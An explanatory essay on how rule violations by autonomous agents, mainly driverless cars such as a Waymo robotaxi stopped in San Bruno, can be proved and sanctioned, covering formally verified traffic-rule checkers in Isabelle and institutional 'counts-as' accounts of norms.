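# Proving that autonomous agents broke or kept the rules, and sanctioning them on that proof

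## What has to be shown before an autonomous agent can be penalised

An autonomous agent is a system that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a driverless car or a software agent that carries out tasks on someone's behalf. When an agent breaks a rule, someone may impose a sanction, such as a fine, a restriction, a suspended permit or a lost privilege. Before that happens, somebody has to show what the agent did, that this broke a rule, and who should bear the sanction. Lawyers, logicians and computer scientists disagree about how to show these things. Most of the argument concerns driverless cars, because their rules, records and penalties are the most developed.

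On the night of 26 to 27 September 2025, police looking for drunk drivers in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, saw a Waymo robotaxi make an illegal U-turn at a light. It happened "right in front of them", according to a police release quoted in *No driver, no hands, no clue* (Sweeney, 2025). The car had no driver or passenger (ABC7 News, *Waymo pulled over by San Bruno police for making illegal U-turn*, 2025). It pulled over and connected the officers to a Waymo employee, KTNV reported. The officers wrote no ticket because they can ticket only a human driver or operator for a moving violation, a San Bruno sergeant explained in Newsday (2025), although they can leave a parking ticket with the vehicle. They told Waymo about the "glitch" and hoped for reprogramming.

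Penalising that turn would have required five things: a rule that applied to the car, facts about what the car did, a classification of those facts as a violation, the absence of a good reason for the turn, and a party answerable for it. The officers had the rule and the facts, and were confident that the turn was a violation. They did not know whether there was a good reason for it, and they had no party to hold answerable.

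### The five links

A norm is a rule about what is obligatory, forbidden or permitted, and an agent can break it. In *Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues (2013) use the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright's list of what a complete norm specifies: who is subject to it, what action it concerns, in which circumstances, and whether it commands, forbids or permits that action. An agent cannot be punished under a norm that does not apply to it. For example, Rizaldi and Althoff, in *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles*, work from a paraphrase of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a widely ratified 1968 treaty, that exempts priority vehicles from nearly all its rules. An ambulance may therefore do things that a taxi may not. Some rules also carry no penalty of their own. Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025), who turned the junction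 rules of the UK Highway Code into a computer program in *Mind the Gaps*, point out that the Code's "MUST" rules rest on statutes and mark offences, while most of the others describe how a good driver behaves.

The facts come from a monitor, which is a person, program or agent that compares behaviour with norms and reports violations. In San Bruno the monitors were two police officers with a clear view. Without facts there is only an accusation, and facts from a bad source may be no better. Andrighetto and colleagues note that monitors make mistakes, that other agents can interfere with them, and that in law, detecting a violation illegally can void its effects.

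Classification is easy to overlook because people do it without noticing. If a car drives through a petrol station and comes out facing the other way, position data can show that it reversed direction. Whether it made a U-turn depends on what "U-turn" means, which position data cannot settle. Without correct classification, the authority has an accurate description of the movement but has not shown a violation.

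An agent that breaks a rule may have a good reason. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) describes a car that is going too fast to stop and must either collide or cross a double solid line, where it would hit nothing. The car crosses the line because its designers ranked the rule against collisions above the rule about lines. It has still broken the rule about lines, but it has a justification, which *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines as a reason for which the agent should not be sanctioned. An excuse, by contrast, is a plea that compliance was outside the agent's control. An authority that never asks about reasons will fine cars for avoiding collisions. But it need not accept every reason, since the designers chose the ranking and could have chosen another.

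In San Bruno, police saw a robotaxi break a traffic rule, but there was no licence holder in the car to cite. California's citations for moving violations went to a licensed person and counted against that person's licence, a spokesperson for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) explained in the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed*. The breach therefore had no legal consequence for anyone.

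Ordinary liability law would probably not have filled the gap. Sartor and colleagues argue that once a vehicle does all the driving itself (levels 4 and 5 on the standard scale of driving automation), liability falls mostly on manufacturers and programmers. The user is liable only for taking the system beyond its design limits or asking it to disengage. But negligence and product liability, as they describe them, usually require injury or damage, and no report of the U-turn mentions either. A penalty for breaking a traffic rule has to apply even when nobody is hurt. From 1 July 2026, an officer in California can use a notice of AV noncompliance to report an alleged violation against the manufacturer.

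Slavkovik and colleagues propose a case record that contains nearly the same elements. Each event gets an identifier, an actor, an act, a time, a context, a set of evidence, an account of what happened and, optionally, an argument in the agent's defence. The institution uses the context to work out which norms apply. The act, time and evidence supply the facts, and the argument supplies the reason. The record has no field for classification, because the institution has to derive it by comparing the rest of the record with the norms. It also has no separate field for the party who answers for the act. That works for an agent with an account to suspend or a deposit to lose, but the record for a robotaxi would need to name the company as well as the car.

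All this labour would be unnecessary if the car simply could not make the turn. Making a violation impossible by design is called regimentation, and Andrighetto and colleagues illustrate it with public transport. On some railways a passenger can board without a ticket and may meet an inspector, who imposes a penalty. A metro station with gates keeps the ticketless passenger out. Even the gates only make the violation rare, they add, because a determined passenger can break them. Obligations are harder still to regiment: a barrier can stop an agent from acting, but no barrier can make an autonomous agent act when it should. Waymo says that it designed its system to follow the rules of the road, and the car turned anyway. (Whether anyone should want agents that cannot break rules is a further dispute.)

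### Why the evidence has to be better, and why it can be

When police stop a human driver, they can ask the person who made the decision why she turned, watch her face and smell her breath, and a court can later question her under oath. The San Bruno officers could question a Waymo employee over a communication link, but nothing in the reports suggests that this employee had chosen the turn.

The two officers at the roadside also could not check for themselves what the car had recorded about the light, the signs and the plan it was following. Waymo held any such records, and said publicly that it was looking into the situation. The DMV is in a stronger position than the officers, but it too depends on what the company supplies. In November 2026 it barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways after they had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. The bar stays until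 Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to such zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

The same case shows that an autonomous agent may be changed before an investigator tests it. Waymo's cars failed to recognise construction zones in April and May, and in June the company recalled nearly 3,900 of them over the software fault. If the recall changed the software, as one would expect, an investigator who tested a car in July was not testing the version that had failed in May. Human drivers also change after an accident, but a software update can quickly replace the driver in every car in a fleet. To reconstruct the decision, the investigator needs the version that was running at the time and a record of its inputs.

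A driverless car, however, can keep a trace, the recorded sequence of its states and actions over time. In Rizaldi and Althoff's version, the trace comes from a black box. It contains the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration, which vary continuously, and the lanes it occupies and the state of its brake lights, which change at discrete moments. They assume that the box holds the same data for nearby vehicles. No human driver could testify to any of this with comparable precision. A timestamped trace would also show when the San Bruno stop took place, which ABC7 News reports as Friday night and Newsday as early Saturday morning.

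A record might include the agent's reasons. The simulated vehicles that Sartor and colleagues built consult a set of logical rules before they enter a junction, and the system can log the chain of rules that led to each answer and translate it into English. The log is made at the moment of decision, whereas a human driver who explains herself an hour later has to reconstruct her reasons. Some agents in the simulation act as monitors and log potential violations, and "validators" then decide which of these deserve punishment. The same may not be possible with a robotaxi. The simulation has only three roads and two intersections and uses no machine learning, and the researchers assume that the sensor readings are correct. A car steered by a learned network does not automatically produce a chain of rules that explains its decisions.

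The evidence must meet a standard of proof, which sets how probable a violation must be before a sanction may follow. Criminal courts in the common-law world convict only beyond reasonable doubt, while civil courts usually require only that the claim be more likely true than not. Different standards make sense because the harm done by each kind of mistake varies. Let p be the probability that the agent broke the norm, a the harm of sanctioning it wrongly, and b the harm of wrongly letting it go. A sanction is worth imposing when p × b is greater than (1 − p) × a, or equivalently when p is greater than a / (a + b). If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is one half. If wrongly suspending a fleet does nine times the harm of wrongly leaving it running, the threshold is 0.9. The same recording might therefore justify a request to fix the software but be too weak to justify suspending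 a permit. For a fleet that may drive into construction crews, b is large too, which lowers the threshold.

### What a proof can establish

Proof here means any record or derivation that lets a third party check a verdict that an agent kept or broke the rules. Examples include a mathematical proof and an officer's signed statement with a video attached.

What has to be proved depends on whether the proof comes before deployment or after the event. Andrighetto and colleagues distinguish designing a system to comply with given norms from checking whether a system does comply. Before deployment, the proof must show that every trace the system could produce satisfies the norm, while afterwards it concerns only the trace the system produced on one occasion. The general claim implies the particular one only if the car behaved as the model behind the proof assumed, with working sensors and on roads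 of the kind in the model. A certificate issued before deployment therefore does not rebut the testimony of an officer who watched the turn. One lawful trip is also weak evidence that the next will be lawful. The DMV's freeway order draws on both kinds of evidence, since past incursions were the ground for the restriction and a demonstration about future driving is the condition for lifting it.

A different distinction separates proof of compliance, which clears the agent, from proof of violation, which condemns it. One might think of these as two outcomes of a single test, but they demand very different amounts of evidence. Rizaldi and Althoff write compliance as

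ρ, E ⊨ Φ₁ ∧ Φ₂ ∧ … ∧ Φₙ

which means that the trace ρ, in the environment E, satisfies every one of the n rules. To clear the car, someone must establish the whole conjunction for the whole trip. To show a violation, it is enough that one rule failed at one moment. The San Bruno officers saw a few seconds of driving, which sufficed to report a violation and could never have cleared the car of speeding ten minutes earlier. Missing data have the same lopsided effect. A gap in the trace defeats a complete proof of compliance, while a violation recorded outside the gap stands.

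Proof of compliance also clears an agent only of breaking the rules on the list. Rizaldi and Althoff argue that a vehicle which provably satisfied the traffic rules throughout its operation cannot be responsible for a collision. Their list has five highway rules and an exemption for priority vehicles, and none of the five covers U-turns. Proof of a violation does not settle whether the agent had a justification or who should pay. When the record is not enough to prove either compliance or violation, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. The DMV's freeway order places that burden on Waymo for future driving.

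### Where the disagreement lies

There are four competing views on what has to be shown. Rizaldi and Althoff favour mathematical proof, in which engineers translate the rules into logic and check the trace, a record of the agent's behaviour, against them. A second view holds that a trace cannot establish a violation until an institution has interpreted it, because only the institution's rules give a movement on the road its legal meaning. Slavkovik and colleagues want reasons to be heard, because an agent sometimes ought to break a norm and detection alone cannot identify when. California has taken the simplest approach, in which ordinary evidence such as an officer's observation goes to a regulator and the company is answerable for its cars.

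These views differ on three questions. The first is whether anyone can make general rules precise enough to check. *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, 2017) describes a mismatch between a car's behaviour, which is expressed as positions, velocities and accelerations, and rules that use phrases like "maintaining safe distance". The second is whether outsiders can trust a record that the accused company largely makes and keeps. The third is whether sanctions based on such a record do any good. The freeway case is discouraging so far on this last question. CBS News reported that the incidents of November 2026 came after corrective actions and despite an earlier restriction, and that in one of them three Waymo cars drove into the same construction closure.

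## The case for mathematical proof of compliance

Engineers have set the most demanding standard for what has to be shown. In 2015, Rizaldi and Althoff, at the Technical University of Munich, considered a collision between two autonomous vehicles in which it is unclear which vehicle is responsible. They treated traffic rules as engineering requirements, like those for a braking system, and therefore concluded that a vehicle that provably met them all cannot be responsible for the collision.

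This argument depends on two claims. The first is that the vehicle broke no rule, and the second is that the law does not hold a vehicle responsible if it broke no rule. Nearly all the technical work supports the first claim, while the second is weaker and gets very little defence.

Checking a trace against a formula has an advantage over relying on a car's explanation of its actions, because the checker needs to know only the car's position, speed and surroundings, not why a learned network steered left. *Formal specification, monitoring, and verification of autonomous vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (Rizaldi, 2019) compares monitoring to black-box testing, where engineers deliberately ignore a system's inner workings and look only at its behaviour. A manufacturer can use the formulas before an accident and an investigator can use the same ones afterwards, so the manufacturer knows in advance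 what the investigator will check.

### From the black box to a verdict

Rizaldi and Althoff represent the trace as a finite list of events, each either a stretch of continuous motion or an instantaneous change. A car that brakes for three seconds would produce two events, the brake light coming on and then three seconds of deceleration.

Their five highway rules become formulas about traces. A driver should avoid damaging other road users or the road, keep to the rightmost lane except when overtaking, adapt speed to the conditions, leave enough distance for an emergency stop by the vehicle in front, and brake only for safety reasons and with brake lights on. The formula for brake lights is the simplest:

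for every time t in the trace: acceleration(t) < 0 → brake-lights-on(t)

In words, whenever the car is slowing down, its brake lights are on.

No program can test this at every instant one by one, because even a tenth of a second contains infinitely many instants. But the list of events is finite, so the procedure goes through the events instead. For each stretch of motion it checks that either the lights are on or the acceleration never falls below zero. The researchers then want a proof that the procedure is correct, which they write as

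check(ρ, E) = True ⇔ ρ, E ⊨ Φ

where ρ, E and Φ are again the trace, the environment and a rule. The double arrow contains two promises. If the procedure returns True, the trace really does satisfy the rule, so a car that broke the rule cannot get a clean result. And if the trace satisfies the rule, the procedure returns True, so a car that kept the rule cannot fail. Logicians call these properties soundness and completeness.

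Rizaldi and Althoff used Isabelle, a theorem prover that accepts a proof only if every step follows logically from earlier ones. In 2015 they reported a finished correctness proof for only the brake-light procedure. For the other four rules, they had formulas and a general recipe for deriving a procedure.

The formulas also omit parts of the rules. The speed formula compares the car's speed with the posted limit but leaves out visibility and road friction, because the researchers found visibility especially hard to express. The braking formula covers the lights but leaves out the requirement to brake only for "safety reasons", a term they call very abstract. They hope that roadside infrastructure will one day transmit speed limits that account for visibility and friction, and that predictions of where other vehicles could go will make "safety reasons" measurable.

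### Turning German overtaking law into formulas

In 2017 Rizaldi and colleagues, now including lawyers from a research centre on robot law in Würzburg, turned to a harder provision, section 5(4) of the German traffic code (Straßenverkehrsordnung, StVO), which governs overtaking. A driver who moves to the left lane to overtake must not endanger anyone following in that lane, must return to the right lane as soon as possible, and must not obstruct the overtaken vehicle.

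The team split the job into two steps. The first, codification, is writing the legal rule as a logical formula while leaving its terms undefined. The second, concretisation, is defining those terms in measurable quantities, such as metres and seconds. Codification alone would give an engineer a formula that contains the phrase "safe distance" but doesn't specify how many metres that is.

For codification they used linear temporal logic, which adds operators about time to ordinary logic. The only one needed here is G, for "globally", which means "at every moment". The three formulas are:

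- G (begin-overtaking → sd-rear). At every moment, if the car is moving out to overtake, it is keeping a safe distance from the vehicles behind it.
- G (merging ↔ safe-to-return). At every moment, the car starts to move back to its original lane if, and only if, it is far enough ahead to do so safely.
- G (finish-overtaking → sd-rear). At every moment, if the car is completing its return, it is keeping a safe distance from the vehicle it has overtaken.

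Lawyers had to interpret these rules before anyone could formalize them. The word "endangered", for example, doesn't specify a distance. According to the team's legal analysis, German courts allow an overtaking driver to make a follower slow down, as long as the follower can do so safely and without hitting the overtaking car. The team therefore interpreted both "endangered" and "obstructed" as "left without a safe distance". It interpreted "as soon as possible" as the moment when the gap to the overtaken car is large enough.

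Defining "overtaking" concretely requires four time points. At t₁ the car first touches the line between the lanes, and at t₂ it is entirely in the left lane. At t₃ it touches the line again on its way back, and at t₄ it is entirely in its original lane. The car is beginning to overtake from t₁ until t₂, merging at t₃, and finishing from t₃ until t₄.

To find these points, the program needs a map and a way to locate the car on it. The team models each lane as a strip between two chains of straight segments, and each car as a rectangle. A car is inside a lane if all four corners lie in the strip and no edge of the rectangle crosses a boundary. The program steps through the recorded rectangles until the car first touches the line, then until the car has crossed it, and so on. The team proved in Isabelle that the time points found this way fit their definitions.

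### How far is a safe distance?

The German rule gives no figure for a safe distance. According to the legal commentary that the team consulted, the following vehicle must be able to stop behind the one in front if that vehicle makes an unexpected emergency stop. The distance needed depends on the road surface, both vehicles' speeds and, for human drivers, response time.

Suppose that the front car brakes as hard as it can, and that the rear car continues at its old speed for a reaction time r and then brakes too. Let vₑ and vₒ be the speeds of the rear and front cars, and aₑ and aₒ their braking rates, written here as positive numbers. The rear car travels vₑ·r before it brakes and vₑ²/(2aₑ) while it brakes. The front car travels vₒ²/(2aₒ). In the simple case, the rear car stops short of the front car if the gap at the start is larger than

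vₑ·r + vₑ²/(2aₑ) − vₒ²/(2aₒ)

Suppose a rear car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) behind a front car at 25 m/s (90 km/h), and both can brake at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 30 metres during a one-second reaction time and another 56.25 metres while braking. The front car stops in 39.06 metres, so the gap must be more than about 47 metres. If the rear car can brake at only 6 m/s², its braking distance rises to 75 metres and the required gap to about 66 metres.

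The proof is most useful where the simple formula is wrong. The formula compares only the cars' stopping points, so it can miss a collision that happens before they stop. Suppose the rear car is travelling at 30 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², while the front car is travelling at 28 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s², again with a reaction time of one second. The simple formula gives a safe gap of 7.9 metres. With a gap of 10 metres, it puts the rear car's stopping point about two metres behind the front car's. But the rear car would hit the front car before either had stopped, because it is still going much faster than the front car when it starts to brake. The safe gap is about 12.7 metres.

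Rizaldi and colleagues divide the problem into five cases, according to where the rear car would stop and where both cars are when the reaction time ends. The cars cannot collide if the rear car stops before it reaches the place where the front car began to brake, and they must collide if it would stop beyond the front car's stopping point. The hard case, in which the cars might meet while both are still moving, has its own formula. It applies only if the rear car brakes harder than the front car, is still faster when the reaction time ends, and needs less time to stop from that point. The team proved that the resulting checker, which selects the right formula, is sound and complete for this model of braking.

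In the example at 30 and 25 m/s, the rear car does not brake harder than the front car on either assumption, so the hard case does not arise and the simple formula is enough. A gap of 55 metres is lawful if the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² but unlawful if it brakes at 6 m/s².

The reaction time matters just as much. An earlier version of the checker, described in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules* (Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff, 2016), set it to zero on the grounds that an autonomous vehicle can react almost instantly. At the same speeds, the required gap is then only 17 metres.

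| Reaction time | Rear car brakes at | Gap required | Verdict on a 55 m gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 8 m/s² | 17 m | lawful |
| 1 s | 8 m/s² | 47 m | lawful |
| 1 s | 6 m/s² | 66 m | unlawful |

All three rows follow from valid proofs, and Isabelle can't be used to choose between them. Someone has to decide which braking the law means, and in a contested case that decision would matter more than the proof. The law could mean the braking this car could manage on that wet road, the braking of a typical car, or the worst braking a cautious driver would allow for.

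### What happened when the checkers ran

The 2017 team tested its monitor on one simulated overtaking manoeuvre produced by an existing motion controller. The overtaking car and a car following in the left lane both drove at 16.7 m/s, and the car being overtaken drove at 11.1 m/s. Every car had a reaction time of one second and could brake at 8 m/s². The manoeuvre satisfied the formulas against endangering and obstructing others, but violated the formula about returning to the right lane because the car did not return as soon as it safely could.

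This failure looks odd given the distances involved. Assuming constant speeds, the safe-distance formula would have allowed the overtaking car to pull back in after about 4.5 seconds, when it was only about 1.4 metres ahead of the slower car, because it was pulling away. The controller waited until 7.3 seconds, when the gap had grown to about 17 metres. The monitor therefore marked the car as a violator because it had not moved back in when it was less than two metres ahead. Under the team's own legal analysis, a driver returning to the right lane must not force others to brake, and many people would brake if a car appeared 1.4 metres ahead of them.

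The formula is probably even stricter than the team intended. "Merging" is true only at t₃, but returning remains safe after t₃, at least when the overtaking car is faster. The two sides of the double arrow then have different truth values just after t₃, so even a car that returned at the first permissible instant would violate the formula.

The team showed that the trace passes if the double arrow becomes a single one, so that the car may merge only when it is safe. But this version drops the requirement to merge "as soon as possible", so a car that stayed in the left lane for an hour would satisfy it. They mention a richer logic that could allow the driver a fixed time to return. That would be a sensible repair, though someone would have to choose the time limit.

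Rizaldi and colleagues gave the 2016 checker a much larger test, using 45 minutes of recorded human traffic on about 640 metres of US Highway 101. They estimated each vehicle's braking from typical tyre friction, at 7.84 m/s² for a car and 6.86 m/s² for a truck. Of 3,915,006 data points, 99.74% showed a safe distance. Two checkers built on different mathematics produced the same figure, as their proofs implied they would, with one taking 169 seconds and the other 1,068.

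This test shows that the software can process real data in quantity. It says less about how safely those people drove, because the checker assumed that they reacted instantly. A negative verdict also does not mean that anyone crashed. It means that the two cars would have collided if both had braked fully from that moment. (Researchers have since tested larger sets of rules on recorded traffic.)

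### Why an outsider might believe the verdict

With a theorem prover, a court or regulator does not have to take a manufacturer's word that its checker works. Rizaldi and Immler (2020), in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*, published the safe-distance proof in the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public collection of proofs for the theorem prover Isabelle, under a licence that lets anyone reuse it. Anyone who doubts the proof can download it and have Isabelle recheck every step.

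Isabelle can also generate the checking program from the definitions in the proof, so no programmer has to copy the formulas by hand and risk a mistake. The sceptic still has to trust Isabelle, its code generator and the computer that runs the program. For the 2017 test, she also had to trust ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds its results. The team accepted this because the test was only a numerical example.

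Programmers can reduce the trust a monitor requires by building it to output a proof with every verdict, which a small independent program then checks. The monitor itself can be large, fast and full of errors, because the checker would reject the proof of a wrong verdict.

Such a proof can be simple for formulas like the three above. To prove a violation of G (begin-overtaking → sd-rear), the monitor identifies one moment when the car was moving out to overtake and the distance behind it was not safe. It attaches the positions, speeds and braking rates for that moment, so a judge could check the result with a calculator. A proof of compliance has to cover the whole trace, and an hour of driving at ten samples a second has 36,000 moments, so another program would have to check it.

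In a dispute, a verdict of just True or False would give the parties nothing to argue about. If the monitor also reports the moment and the numbers, the company can answer that the follower's brakes were better than assumed, or that the recorded position was wrong. A verified checker such as the Munich one gives good reason to believe the calculation is right, but the parties still need to see the inputs.

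### From the trace to the road

All of these proofs show whether a trace satisfies a formula, but not whether the trace describes what happened. Rizaldi accepts this limit. Full verification of an autonomous vehicle would have to cover its sensors, processors and operating system, which he calls "a tall order". His thesis covers the motion planner and assumes that sensor readings are within certain bounds. He also cannot prove the braking model's assumptions in the logic, so he states them explicitly. He points to conformance checking, which tests whether a real system behaves as its model does.

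His thesis does deal with honest imprecision in two ways. The first is to replace each number with an interval that certainly contains the true value. If the gap is between 54 and 56 metres and the required distance is between 46 and 48, the gap is safe whatever the exact values are. The software counts one quantity as smaller than another only if its whole interval lies below the other's, and it rounds outwards so that computer arithmetic cannot produce a false assurance.

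The other concerns what happens between samples, since a car recorded in its lane at two moments may have touched the line in between. Rizaldi draws a circle that contains every position the car could have reached, centred on the point where it would be at constant velocity. The radius is ½·a·t², where a is the largest possible acceleration and t is the time since the last sample. With a limit of 8 m/s², the radius is 4 centimetres after a tenth of a second and 4 metres after a full second. The more often the car's position is recorded, the less doubt remains about whether it stayed in its lane.

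In the Highway 101 test, Rizaldi and colleagues also ran a version of the checker that used intervals to allow for measurement error. With an uncertainty of 0.125 in the data, the share of points it could certify as safe fell from 99.74% to 90.92%. The other 9% were not all unsafe, because this version returns False both when the distance is too short and when the data are too imprecise to tell. A False result therefore cannot prove a violation. To penalise a car on imprecise data, an authority would need a checker that reports a violation only if every value in the intervals amounts to one.

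None of this helps if the record is false or incomplete, because an interval calculated from such a record can't reliably show whether the agent kept the rules.

### From the formula to the law

Isabelle also cannot check whether a formula means what the law means. According to the 2016 paper, "one only has to trust how we specify the notion of safe distance", but that specification is most of what a lawyer could dispute.

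The 2015 formulas show how easily a traffic rule can be mistranslated into logic. The rule on keeping right should exempt both overtaking cars and priority vehicles. As printed, the formula requires the rightmost lane whenever the car is not a priority vehicle *or* is not overtaking. An ordinary car is never a priority vehicle, so it breaks the rule whenever it moves out to overtake. The explanation beside the formula makes clear that Rizaldi and Althoff meant to allow overtaking, so the "or" should have been an "and". The speed formula has a similar but smaller flaw. It requires a speed strictly below the limit, so a car doing exactly 100 in a 100 zone breaks it. Both formulas are well-formed logic, so a theorem prover would not flag either error.

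Choices of definition are harder to settle than slips like these, which are easy to fix once somebody notices them. In the 2017 version, a manoeuvre counts as overtaking only if the car returns to its original lane. If the car pulls out and stays out, the program discards t₁ and t₂ and starts looking for a new manoeuvre from the new lane. A car could therefore swerve in front of a faster one and stay in the left lane without ever breaking the formula against endangering followers, though it might break some other rule about changing lanes.

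Section 5(4) also requires enough space at the side when passing, especially for pedestrians and cyclists. Rizaldi reports that the legal experts put this at one metre, but none of the three formulas includes it. A car could pass a motorcyclist with a gap of only 20 centimetres and still satisfy all three.

Rizaldi anticipates part of this objection. He admits that not everyone will agree with reading "endangered" and "obstructed" as statements about distance. He notes that the Vienna Convention also requires drivers not to cause noise or raise dust and smoke, and that the UK Highway Code warns that litter thrown from a vehicle could endanger motorcyclists. He replies that a motion planner represents only positions, speeds and orientations, so safe distance is the only sensible reading for it.

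This is convincing as advice for building a planner, but much less so as an account of what the law prohibits, because a court can consider things the planner cannot represent. If a car frightens a cyclist into a ditch without ever coming closer than the formula allows, a judge may still find that it endangered her. The better defence of the formulas is that disagreement about a written formula is more productive than disagreement about a vague word. The 1.4 metres came to light only because somebody had written "as soon as possible" as a numerical condition. In 2015, Rizaldi and Althoff listed validation of their formulas by legal and transport experts as future work, and the legal analysis behind the overtaking formulas was a start on this.

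### From keeping the rules to not being responsible

Even a perfect translation would not establish the legal claim that a vehicle which broke no rule is not responsible for a collision. This claim has a particular problem in the 2015 version, which turns the rule against causing damage into a formula requiring that the space occupied by the car never overlap with the space occupied by any other road user. The formula does not account for who drove into whom, so a car waiting in a traffic jam breaks the rule if a lorry hits it from behind.

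This undermines the purpose of the proof, which was to protect vehicles that have been in a collision from being held responsible for it. Full compliance includes this formula, so, taken literally, only a vehicle that has not been in a collision can prove full compliance.

The safe-distance formula can also lead to the wrong car being blamed. It applies at every moment to the gap between a car and the nearest vehicle ahead. If another driver cuts in ten metres ahead at motorway speed, the car behind may break the rule before it could have reacted.

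Removing the no-collision formula from the list, while keeping the rules about lanes, speed, distance and lights, would allow a car to prove compliance after a crash. It would also remove the closest thing on the list to a general duty of care, because the formula represents Article 7 of the convention, on avoiding damage to others. A car could then detect another car drifting slowly towards its lane, have plenty of time and room to slow down, continue at the legal speed, collide, and still prove that it had complied. Many people would say that it should have slowed down. They would usually be right under the law of negligence, where obeying the traffic code is good evidence of reasonable care but is not generally conclusive.

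Rizaldi and Althoff plan to formalise as many rules as possible. A longer list would catch more bad driving, and it could include, for example, a rule about neighbouring vehicles that drift. But a general duty of care exists partly for situations that nobody thought to list, so adding rules will not replace it.

These objections leave room for a more limited claim, that a proof can show an investigator where to look, even though she must still decide who was at fault. Suppose that car B runs into the back of car A after A brakes suddenly. The safe-distance theorem rules out a collision if the gap was large enough and both cars braked as the model assumes, so at least one of those conditions must have failed. B may have been too close, reacted late or braked too weakly, or A may have stopped harder than the model allows. With a good trace, the investigator can find out which. If B kept its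 distance and reacted in time but its brakes delivered 6 m/s² where the calculation assumed 8, she can turn from the driving software to the brakes, the road surface and whoever chose the figure of 8.

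## The case that a violation depends on an institution's interpretation

Rizaldi and colleagues had to decide what "endangers" means before they could prove anything about overtaking. Some logicians and computer scientists who study institutions think such decisions matter more than the proof, because only the rules of an institution such as a court or regulator can make a movement a violation.

### Why legislators write abstract rules on purpose

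Grossi and Dignum argue in *From Abstract to Concrete Norms in Agent Institutions* that abstraction lets a norm cover a wide range of situations and stay in force for a long time without amendment. For example, a ban on "endangering" other road users applied to electric scooters as soon as people started riding them. A minimum passing distance in metres may look like more careful drafting to an engineer, but it would have to differ for a lorry on ice and a scooter in a car park.

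The drawback is that an abstract norm gives a monitor nothing specific to look for. Grossi and Dignum use the example of a rule against discriminating by age. A logician can write it as a symbol for "forbidden" in front of an action called "discriminate", but a software agent is very unlikely to have an action of that name. A program that screens job applicants reads dates of birth, compares numbers and sends messages. A driverless car has commands for steering and braking but none for endangering people. An emergency service may have a duty to take "adequate measures", but its log contains only times and messages.

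Dutch rules on police registers show how officials can close this gap. Police may enter personal data in a register of severe criminality only about certain people, such as suspects. Anyone who builds the database has to know what "personal data" covers, so a model regulation lists what the register may contain, including financial and corporate data and data about nationality. Different data can count as personal data in another kind of police register, and the abstract rule can stay the same because each register has its own list.

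### From a message number to a violation

The philosopher John Searle distinguished brute facts, which hold regardless of anyone's rules, from institutional facts, which exist only because of rules. He connected the two with rules of the form "A counts as B in context C". *A Formal Road from Institutional Norms to Organizational Structures* (Grossi, Dignum and Meyer, 2007) illustrates the difference with a car. It is a brute fact that the car has wheels, but an institutional fact that it is a "vehicle" in the technical legal sense.

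A violation is also an institutional fact, so no sensor can measure it. On this analysis, "A is obligatory" means that not doing A counts as a violation, and "B is forbidden" means that doing B counts as one. An authority therefore needs two kinds of counts-as rule to reach a verdict from a record. A classification rule gives a physical event an institutional meaning, such as "overtaking" or "informing a superior". A violation rule then determines whether that institutional fact breaks or fulfils a norm.

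Grossi and colleagues work through the steps for a public web service that must not discriminate by citizenship. Suppose that it sends message 33 to Dutch applicants and message 38 to everyone else. To reach a verdict, an auditor needs these rules:

- Sending message 33 counts as accepting an applicant.
- Sending message 38 counts as rejecting an applicant.
- Accepting applicants who are Dutch and rejecting those who are not counts as discriminating by citizenship.
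- Discriminating by citizenship counts as a violation.

The server's log would contain only the applicants' details and the message numbers. An auditor with a perfect copy of it could still not find the violation, because she would not know that message 38 was a rejection.

### Why classification and violation need separate rules

A rule that skips the middle steps and goes straight from the message to the violation can go wrong, because the same message may fulfil a norm in one situation but not in another. In an example from Dutch crisis management, an emergency worker has to inform a superior, and a spoken "ok" counts as informing her in both a minor and a major incident. The "ok" fulfils the norm in a minor incident but not in a major one, where the norm requires traceable communication.

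Suppose the service had a single rule that a spoken "ok" in a major incident is a violation. That rule would leave out that the superior now knows. Other norms may depend on her knowing, such as a duty to act on what she has heard. She could not excuse herself by saying the worker should have put it in writing.

The two kinds of rule also change at different times and for different reasons. An incident can grow from minor to major within an hour, which changes only what fulfils the norm. The service might also adopt a new radio code, which changes only what counts as informing a superior. A service with six ways of acknowledging an order and four levels of incident would need 24 combined rules, one for each pairing, and adding a fifth level would take six more. With separate rules, it would need to add only one, stating what the new level requires.

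Traffic rules work the same way. A court might decide that a car moving at 1 km/h counts as stopped, and that definition would apply on every street. A city might ban stopping on one street. The court and the city can decide independently, and a monitor that keeps the definition of stopping separate from the bans on it can adopt both decisions without being rewritten.

Robotics researchers have built this separation into their software. *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2018) describes football as a set of roles, actions, objects and norms, such as the norm that a goalkeeper must defend the goal. A separate "grounding" connects these to a particular place and group of players. Two trees might count as goalposts for children in a meadow, while robots at a tournament would need a different grounding for the same norms. The grounding can also connect one physical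 behaviour to several institutional actions. For example, a car that moves into the left lane may be changing lanes, overtaking and obstructing the car behind at once, and each of these actions has its own norm.

### Three meanings of "counts as"

Logicians distinguish three meanings of "counts as", and a single verdict may use all of them. If a city adopts the rule that a vehicle standing still for more than three minutes counts as parked, that rule is *constitutive*, because it helps define parking in that city. "A taxi counts as a vehicle" is *classificatory*, because it means only that every taxi is a vehicle, and nobody had to enact it. Together, the two statements imply that a taxi that has stood still for four minutes counts as parked. This conclusion is a *proper classification*, which means that it holds in this city but not everywhere.

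Someone who disputes the verdict would challenge each of these differently. She could ask who adopted the three-minute rule and whether they had the power to do so. She could dispute, on the evidence, that the thing at the kerb was a taxi. If she accepts both the rule and the fact, she can dispute the conclusion only by finding an error in the reasoning or an exception to the rule.

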